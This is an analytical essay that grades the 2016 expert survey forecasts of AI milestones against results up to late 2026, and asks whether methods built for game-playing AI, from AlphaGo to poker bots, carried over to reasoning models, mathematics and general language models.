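In May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage each of 32 narrow tasks, several of them games, and when it would outperform people at everything. Ten years later, the predicted dates for many of the narrow tasks have passed.

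For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 authors from two leading 2015 conferences, and 352 replied. Each person saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so the samples for single tasks are small, with 24 people answering the StarCraft question. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of choosing to, even if no lab would choose to.

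Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second wording usually produced later forecasts. The median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years with the first wording, and 16 with the second (Grace 2017).

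### Why the date for human-level AI is 2056 or 2061

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents who were asked when the chance of this would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, or 2056. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) rounds this to 2057. Respondents who were instead asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

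The 2061 figure combines both groups. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years.

Some respondents instead estimated when machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply. Their average forecast was 122 years, a gap that makes the five-year difference look small. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, which would make their answers sensitive to small changes in wording.

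### How the task forecasts scored

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the 32 narrow forecasts. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks and estimated that the experts had expected about 9 (Levermore, 2023).

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Three of the survey's forecasts show how it works. Levermore counted the experts as giving poker a 90% chance by then, StarCraft 50% and writing simple Python code 10%. He judged poker and Python done and StarCraft not done, so the score for these three is

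((1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.1)²) ÷ 3 = (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.81) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.36

The experts scored 0.21 over all 32 tasks. If they had expected progress to be 1.5 times slower or faster, they would have scored between 0.26 and 0.29. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest.

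The evidence is weaker than those two numbers suggest, because 0.31 comes from a single shuffle. With Levermore's gradings, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance (9 in 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The experts were right about how many tasks AI would manage but were poor at predicting which ones.

Levermore's method may have made the experts look less accurate than they were. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had stated, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten counted as 10%. Six tasks that AI had done, including the Python one, counted as 10% forecasts and made up more than two thirds of the total error.

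A single verdict can also shift the experts' score. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, while Alexander judged that it could. Changing this verdict adds 0.025 to the experts' score and brings it close to 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

### Did games really lag?

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The experts had given four of the seven game-playing tasks at least an even chance of being done by his cut-off, but he counted only poker as done. He counted none of the three robot tasks as done, which were folding laundry, assembling Lego and winning a 5-kilometre race.

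Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give almost the opposite picture. They surveyed researchers again in 2019 and checked which of the 2016 milestones they tracked had been reached by the start of 2022. They counted only two, and both were games. They counted poker because Pluribus had won at it, and Atari because DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human benchmark in March 2020. Levermore and Alexander both count the Atari task as not done. Either verdict is defensible, because the question was about "all Atari games" and the benchmark covers 57.

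Levermore's coding verdict can also be challenged, in the opposite direction. The survey described a program that could write a sorting algorithm given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models were trained on many copies of such algorithms, so the verdict holds only if "given" refers to what the user supplies and not to what the model learned in training.

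The survey asked what a lab could do, but Levermore could check only what labs had done in public. The clearest example is Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years, their most confident forecast after poker. This had not happened by 2023, but no leading lab appears to have made a serious attempt. DeepMind likewise stopped working on StarCraft before its program was clearly better than the best players. Some of the apparent lag in games therefore reflects companies losing interest in them rather than finding them hard.

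### The same forecasts in December 2026

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 5 years (2021) | Not publicly done |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 years (2026) | Done in 2020 on the standard 57 games |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes' practice | 10 years (2026) | Not settled |
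| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 years (2051) | Done in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and think of them too | 50 years (2066) | Proofs done in 2026; thinking of the theorems less clear |

AlphaStar did not meet two requirements of the StarCraft task. It was not reliably better than the best players, and it received data from the game instead of video. Levermore and Alexander both marked the task as not done in 2023, and no later program is publicly known to have done it.

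The assessment of the Atari forecast follows Zhang and colleagues. They surveyed respondents in late 2019, about half a year before Agent57, who still gave the Atari milestone only a 50% chance of being reached by 2024.

Both 2023 gradings also mark the random-game task as not done. The task has no standard test, and people could easily disagree about which games "including difficult ones" covers.

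The Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America, and a typical entrant solves very few of its problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. This result came about 26 years earlier than the experts had predicted.

The experts' forecasts were even less accurate for theorems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to a hard question. People had posed the problem, so the proof does not show whether AI can think of worthwhile theorems for itself, which the survey required. But the experts presumably expected the proofs to be a large part of the difficulty.

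Researchers' forecasts were still too late in 2023. That year, the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked how long AI would take to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carried a million-dollar prize. The average forecast was 27 years, but the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%.

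The experts misjudged the order of the tasks as well as the dates. Of all 32 tasks, they expected proving theorems to come last and the Putnam second to last. They put StarCraft near the start, 30 years before the Putnam, but AI did the Putnam first. The experts predicted an order for nine pairs of the five tasks in the table. AI did three of those pairs in the predicted order and five in the reverse order. The ninth is undecided because neither task is clearly done.

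Those five tasks include some of the survey's biggest misses, so they are not a fair sample. Across the full list, the experts surveyed in 2016 did somewhat better than chance. By February 2023, AI had done four of the nine tasks they expected it to do within six years, and six of the other 23.

### Was the good score luck?

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different people. ChatGPT was released about three months later, and Alexander judged that it could do five of the remaining tasks almost immediately. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also did not give AI an even chance of winning the World Series of Poker until 2027, although Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to do the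 tasks and the order in which it did them.

His explanation is that people tend to name a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as five to ten years for one that seems moderately hard, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the median shift in forecast dates was three years later. The shift would have been six years if people had given the same number of years each time, and zero if they had kept to the same dates. On this account, the 2016 respondents did well because "five to ten years" happened to be about right for many language tasks then, but the same answer was badly wrong in 2022.

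That seems a better explanation than a sudden loss of expertise. It also means the 2016 score of 0.21 deserves less trust than it would on its own.

Miles Brundage's forecasts are a useful comparison because he stated his probabilities in advance and publicly reviewed the results. He gave even odds that AI would beat a StarCraft professional, and it did, but a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so it is no evidence of skill. The comparison is more useful for showing how much a question's wording matters. Brundage asked about beating a professional player, which happened within two years, while the survey asked about beating the best players by playing from video of the screen, which still hasn't happened after ten years.

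More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting political and economic questions, but both groups expected too little progress.

### Did game wins move the date for general AI?

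| When people answered | What had recently happened | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | No win at Go yet | 2040–2050 |
| May–June 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 2061 |
| September–October 2019 | OpenAI Five and Pluribus won | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | Large language models, but not yet ChatGPT | 2060 |
| October 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | Widespread use of AI agents | 2050 |

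The first date comes from Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The table gives a later date for human-level AI after AlphaGo, but the two dates cannot show what effect AlphaGo had because the surveys used different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace's team deliberately used a stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

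The period from 2016 to 2019 is a better test because it included AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, both poker programs and OpenAI Five. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058, compared with 2060 for the new respondents, even though the 2019 definition was less demanding. They also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again, and among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change could be chance, but there is no sign that three years of game wins brought the date closer.

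The new respondents in 2019 expected AI to do well in the Putnam 29 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, and to write a bestselling novel 25 years earlier, but they did not expect general AI any sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the change for novels. They found no significant correlation between people's forecasts for the tasks and their forecasts for human-level AI.

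One group did give early dates for general AI just after a game win. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed AI experts, roboticists and members of the public who had come to the survey through an article about Libratus. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives the public's median as 2039 and the AI experts' as 2061. The article may have influenced the public's answers, but people who choose to read about AI may already have expected it sooner. There is no way to tell without a similar group who had not read the article.

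The large shift in forecasts came with language models. The average date in Grace's surveys moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in the next year. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers, so the wider sample does not explain the change. Public attention might explain it, since well-known researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI between the two surveys and newspapers covered the subject heavily.

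Forecasts on the website Metaculus show a similar pattern. Alexander writes that the predicted date for a modest form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 came out, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google announced its PaLM model. Some forecasters said PaLM had convinced them that larger models would keep improving. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the forecast, perhaps because these forecasters already expected that trend to continue.

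AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The table's 2026 entry, which gives a date of 2050, comes from a different panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes superforecasters as well as experts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. Because the panel and the definition both differ from those in the 2023 survey, the 2050 date does not show that experts have become more cautious since then.

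The narrow forecasts also can't show which long-range date is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when that progress will lead to human-level AI.

None of the surveys asked directly what a game win would imply. Grace and colleagues asked about StarCraft and human-level AI in separate questions, and asked each person about only a few of the tasks. A survey could measure the link by asking every respondent for two probabilities of human-level AI by 2040, one if a program beats the best StarCraft players by 2020 and one if none does. Answers of 20% and 19% would mean that the respondent considered a StarCraft win almost no evidence about human-level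 AI, while 40% and 10% would mean that they considered it strong evidence.

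## Did the methods built for games carry over to general AI?

Ten years after the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, traced four later Google DeepMind systems back to AlphaGo: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements; AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms; and Gemini, the company's general language model. He wrote that the win in Seoul had convinced him that "the technology was ready" for science.

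That is an ambitious version of the claim about the method, because people wanted these problems solved for their own sake. But a later system can take several things from an earlier one, such as its algorithm, its builders or just their confidence, and only reuse of the algorithm is direct evidence for the claim.

| System | What it took from the game programs | Where its feedback came from |
|---|---|---|
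| AlphaFold 2 | Confidence, money and a few researchers | Protein structures measured in laboratories |
| AlphaProof | AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning | A program that checks proofs |
| AlphaEvolve | The general idea of searching among many candidates | Automatic tests that score each program |
| Gemini | "Some of the techniques", mostly unpublished | Human text, then several kinds of training |

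### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis said in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026) that he started AlphaFold, a project to predict these shapes, as soon as he got back from Seoul. He thought the problem was very like Go because both have far too many possibilities to examine, and he hoped a neural network could learn to guide a search through them.

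AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded in 2020, worked differently. It compares a protein's amino acid sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into a shape by training on the roughly 150,000 structures that laboratories had measured over 50 years. It outputs a shape directly, without a tree search, and it trained without an opponent. The closest it came to self-play was a stage of training on its own most confident predictions.

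AlphaFold 2 shared little with AlphaGo beyond the use of neural networks, which most AI research had adopted by then. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it could not have learned anything without the protein structures people had measured. AlphaGo's win probably made DeepMind more willing to try protein folding. Hassabis recalls that most people thought there would not be enough data to solve it for another 10 or 20 years. But he had been interested in the problem since he was a student, and other groups were already applying neural networks to it, so DeepMind might have tried it without AlphaGo.

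### AlphaProof

Hassabis fairly calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning, and Thomas Hubert, who had worked on AlphaGo Zero, helped lead the project. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

Finding a proof in Lean can be treated as a game for one player. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a step that Lean accepts, and the player wins when nothing remains. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

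1. The program starts with two even numbers, a and b, and the goal of showing that a + b is even.
2. It writes a as 2m and b as 2n. Lean accepts the step and returns a new goal, to show that 2m + 2n is even.
3. It proposes m + n as half of the total. The goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. It applies a rule of algebra that makes the two sides equal. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

As in Go, one part of the network suggests promising moves and another estimates how close the program is to winning. Some steps split a goal into several parts, and the program has to prove them all. The value of such a step therefore depends on its hardest part, much as the value of a chess move depends on the opponent's best reply.

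In self-play, a program practises against an opponent that improves along with it. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so DeepMind needed another source of practice for AlphaProof. It used a language model to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could practise by proving the statement false.

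In July 2024 AlphaProof and a second program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

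AlphaProof is good evidence that methods built for games can work beyond them, because AlphaZero's approach worked on advanced mathematics with fairly few changes. It doesn't show that the approach works without exact rules and fast feedback, since the Lean proof assistant provides both.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to suggest changes to a program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and keeps the best versions as starting points for further changes. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move. The resemblance is loose, because AlphaEvolve is a form of evolutionary algorithm, an older family of methods, and its language model does not learn from the scores.

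One of AlphaEvolve's successes was a faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks multiply constantly. DeepMind had worked on this problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, which used AlphaZero's method and treated the problem as a one-player game. AlphaEvolve, which pairs a general language model with a good test, did better than this direct descendant of the game programs, finding an improvement for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers that AlphaTensor had missed.

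It is hardest to judge how much Gemini draws on the methods built for games. Hassabis writes that a version called Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit, so it differed greatly from AlphaProof. DeepMind has not published enough about Deep Think to show which parts of AlphaGo's method it uses, if any.

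### How language models learn from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning has had its widest effect through reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long line of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. A common way to train such a model has three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer.
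2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others. In the version that Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, use,

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

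If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems of suitable difficulty, whereas a program in self-play always has an opponent at its own level.

An algorithm used to train a game-playing program was later used to train language models, though Hassabis does not mention this. OpenAI trained its Dota program with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much one round of training can change a program's behaviour. It later used the same algorithm to train language models on human ratings. DeepSeek's researchers simplified it into a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*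 (2026) used GRPO to train two language models on 48,000 maths problems. Dota showed that the original algorithm kept working at a very large scale, though researchers did not invent it for Dota and first tested it on simulated robots as well as video games.

### From poker to o1

Noam Brown, who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, later became one of the researchers behind o1. His lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), describe the yearly contest between such programs as a competition to build bigger models. His team's program then lost to professionals in 2015, by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands over 80,000 hands. Two years later Libratus won, largely by calculating during play.

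Brown thought language models had the same gap. In Imbue's podcast *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), he discussed the value of spending more computation on each answer. He said researchers were putting great effort into larger models and more training, but "the inference cost is still fixed", meaning that a model did about as much work on an easy question as on a hard one. When he joined OpenAI that July, he wrote on social media that a general version of the search used in games might make a model a thousand times slower, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

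This was an unusually good forecast. He made it more than a year before o1, which did get better at hard problems when it had longer to think. He also based it on a particular feature of the game programs, so it supports the claim about the method better than general enthusiasm after a win would.

The benefit of thinking for longer carried over, but there is no public sign that o1 used Libratus's regret calculations. The researchers who built o1 told Sequoia Capital that it had developed abilities such as backtracking, in which a model may drop an approach that leads to a contradiction, return to an earlier step and try something else. This resembles tree search, except that the model writes the search as one stretch of text and no separate program keeps track of the branches. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search for its R1 reasoning model but had not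 got it to work well, partly because text allows so many possible continuations.

Extra thinking is most useful when something can recognise a right answer. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The proof checker Lean can pick out a correct proof among the ten with very little compute. But if the task is to write a business plan, someone has to decide which of the ten plans is good, and may not know for years whether they chose well.

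### What games did not supply

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model cannot start that way because random attempts almost never succeed, which is also why random key presses failed on web pages. If it chose all five tokens of an answer at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would be right about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts.

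Training on human text first gives the model a workable starting point and its breadth. According to Latent Space's interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, reasoning models only became possible once language models had reached about the level of GPT-4. In his slides, Brown attributes AI's progress since 2019 mainly to more data and computing power. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking made language models much better at hard problems, but they built on abilities that had not come from games.

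### Does playing games make a language model better at other things?

Researchers have recently tested the claim about the method more directly, by training language models on games and measuring their performance on other tasks. These models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with only three cards. They then averaged the models' scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

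| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains of 8 to 10 points look large for such simple games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Models trained against a fixed opponent improved less because they learned to exploit its weaknesses. Training against random play did not help.

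But only the "base" models, which had little or no training in answering questions, made large gains. The fourth model, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the fifth, already trained to reason, gained 1.4. Game training may mostly teach a base model habits that any practice at solving problems would teach, such as working through cases one by one. Liu and colleagues found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions late in training. That fits their view that the habit carried over, but a model improving at maths for some other reason would probably also use it more.

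In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the SPIRAL training on the smallest model with the original code. On one set of 40 competition problems, the model scored 50% without game training and 45% with it. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same set. The 45% and 50% scores differ by only two problems, so either could be partly luck.

Feng and colleagues' own method did better, scoring 60%. It used GPT-4 to read the games and give more credit for reasoning that was abstract and built on earlier steps, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's judgement rather than the games. The reported fourfold improvement on the 2025 problems from a hard American contest is a rise from one problem out of 30 to four.

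*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports smaller gains from puzzles such as sudoku. Training on seven kinds of puzzle raised a model's average maths score from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training only on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, lowered the score slightly.

The experiment by Creus Castanyer and colleagues is the most informative because it compares training on games with the obvious alternatives, maths and coding. They used the same method to train three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one on 100 games, one on 100 maths problems and one on 100 coding problems. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic, algebra and other puzzles, training on games raised the score from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% for maths and 59.0% for coding.

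Training on games had only a small lead over training on maths, based on a single training run of each. The lead disappeared under shorter length limits, and maths training did better at the two shortest. Some of the game-trained model's gain over the untrained model may come from writing shorter answers, since the untrained model hit the length limit on 22.6% of its attempts and the game-trained model on 6.5%.

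The gains did not clearly extend to competition mathematics or to fixing real software:

| Test | Before | After training on games | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 63.5% | +6.6 to +8.3 |
| MathArena (competition mathematics) | 78.6% | 78.4% | −2.5 to +2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 9.6% | 7.2% | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 8.0% | 8.9% | −1.6 to +3.3 |

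Training on games seems to teach small language models some general reasoning habits, but it seems to add little if they have already learned those habits elsewhere. Larger models might respond differently. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* calls it "actively debated" how much reinforcement learning on one subject helps a model with others. Reinforcement learning as a method has carried over much better than the skills models learn from games. It also works for software repair, because repairs can be checked automatically, and developers get far more from training a model on software than from training it on games.

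### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence that learning and thinking longer work on checkable problems came from AI results in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) appeared on 1 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) followed five weeks later. It contains a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which resolved a question that had been open for about 90 years. In October the company released hundreds more results, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

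Much less is public about how the models became so good. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, in which a group of AI agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Lean therefore confirmed an existing proof, whereas AlphaProof builds its proofs in Lean one step at a time.

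OpenAI began work on the proof after hearing rumours that others had solved such a problem, so the proof does not clearly show what a model can do alone. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related work with Alpöge, using AI tools from both companies. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their drafts and did not get an answer.

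OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, says that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent given a single prompt. If so, the model did most of its searching within its own reasoning, with little outside machinery of the kind AlphaGo used. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning in ten cases, but nothing about how it trained the model.

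In early 2026 mathematicians set AI systems a group of research problems called First Proof, and OpenAI tried them on a model that was still in training. The model solved more of them as training went on, including two within two days of each other. People sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and chose the best of several attempts. Further training evidently helped with research mathematics, but OpenAI did not say what that training consisted of.

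The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended more on human guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting where he thought two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The result was 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper to explain them. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Nobody could have read so long a proof in a day, so a fast and reliable checker was as important here as it had been for AlphaProof.

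These results bear out Brown's bet on longer thinking, and his example of the Riemann hypothesis turned out apt. They are weaker evidence for AlphaGo's particular algorithm, which may not have been used to produce them.

### Where checking is slow or impossible

The systems that learned best had an easy way to tell good work from bad, or a large stock of answers that other people had already produced. Hassabis gave similar reasons at Stanford for starting with games, which have clear objectives and allow endless practice. He also said in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* that "the real world's a lot harder than a game".

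DeepMind's AI co-scientist, which Hassabis also traces to AlphaGo, has no quick way to check its answers. Several agents debate scientific hypotheses and try to improve them. In a test with Imperial College London, the system reached the same explanation for a form of antibiotic resistance that researchers there had found after years of work. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew the explanation was right only because they had done the experiments. Debate between agents can make a hypothesis more plausible, but it cannot replace those experiments, and the system could not run millions of them to learn from.

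For some goals, nobody knows how to write a test. Hassabis thinks that a truly creative AI would have to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go, and that today's systems are nowhere near doing so. A program could check in seconds whether a new game's rules were consistent, but people would have to play the game for many years to learn whether it was worth a lifetime of study.

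## Do today's general models play games well, and does that track their general ability?

Deep Blue could only play chess. Language models have much broader abilities, so they allow the reverse test. If strength at games went with general ability, they should play well without special training.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science contests, and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena, where language models play one another. It began with chess and has since added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk and vote to identify who is secretly a werewolf.

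Eight models entered the opening chess tournament, without an engine to help them. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went out in the first round because it kept proposing illegal moves. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 was playing at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The chess engine Stockfish has a rating of around 3,600. The rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

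1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 2,400 rating points, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in a million games. This figure is only a rough guide, because engines and people earn their ratings in separate pools, and other models have since overtaken o3. But first place in Game Arena shows only that a model plays better than other models, which could all be weak players.

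### Playing StarCraft and writing programs that play it

The same problem arises in Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, which reports 171 matches between language models at StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. But Swerdlow judged that no model got beyond beginner level, and that a human novice using one simple early attack would have won every game.

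Brood War runs in real time, so the opponent keeps building while a model thinks. Astra took 12.6 actions a minute in those 18 games, whereas AlphaStar averaged 277 at StarCraft II. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 wrote 11,138 tokens of reasoning, gave six batches of commands and never produced a fighting unit. Some models found that sending a single worker into the enemy base could make the opponent spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond.

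Astra won more games as its reasoning setting rose: 14 of 18 at low, 16 at medium and all 18 at xhigh. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, won 12, 13 and 11 at the same settings, differences small enough to be luck.

The models also coordinated badly. OpenAI's models often assigned the economy, unit production and army control to separate subagents that hardly communicated. The army subagent sent each new unit to attack alone, with no information about the larger force the others were planning. The models planned their attacks much better when Swerdlow helped direct the play.

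A model can avoid the time pressure by writing a program that plays in its place. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave nine models an hour each to write such a program for Brood War. Each model started with a bot that only gathers resources, the source code of three simple bots, a combat simulator and a map analysis tool. It could play practice games and read the logs, and its entry was the program it had when the hour ended. Each model did this five times, and each of its five bots played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive bots written by people.

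Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. But against the three strongest human-written bots, Astra's programs won only about 19 of 270 games (7%). This comparison favors the humans, who had far longer than an hour to write their bots. The test also mainly measures programming, so a model could do well on it but play terribly when choosing the moves itself.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon played them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker bots but still scored 37 out of 100, about level with Argon. With only nine models, it is hard to tell whether playing stronger opponents helped models build better bots or whether better models chose stronger opponents.

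### Six months of Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards and picks new cards along the way. Combat is turn-based, so the player can take as long as they like to think, but a bad choice of card may not matter until hours later, and one death ends the run.

General models improved quickly at the video game Slay the Spire. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduces SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models play by clicking on the screen. The best models had been struggling to beat the game at all, but six months later they won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting, and Astra won 98%, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

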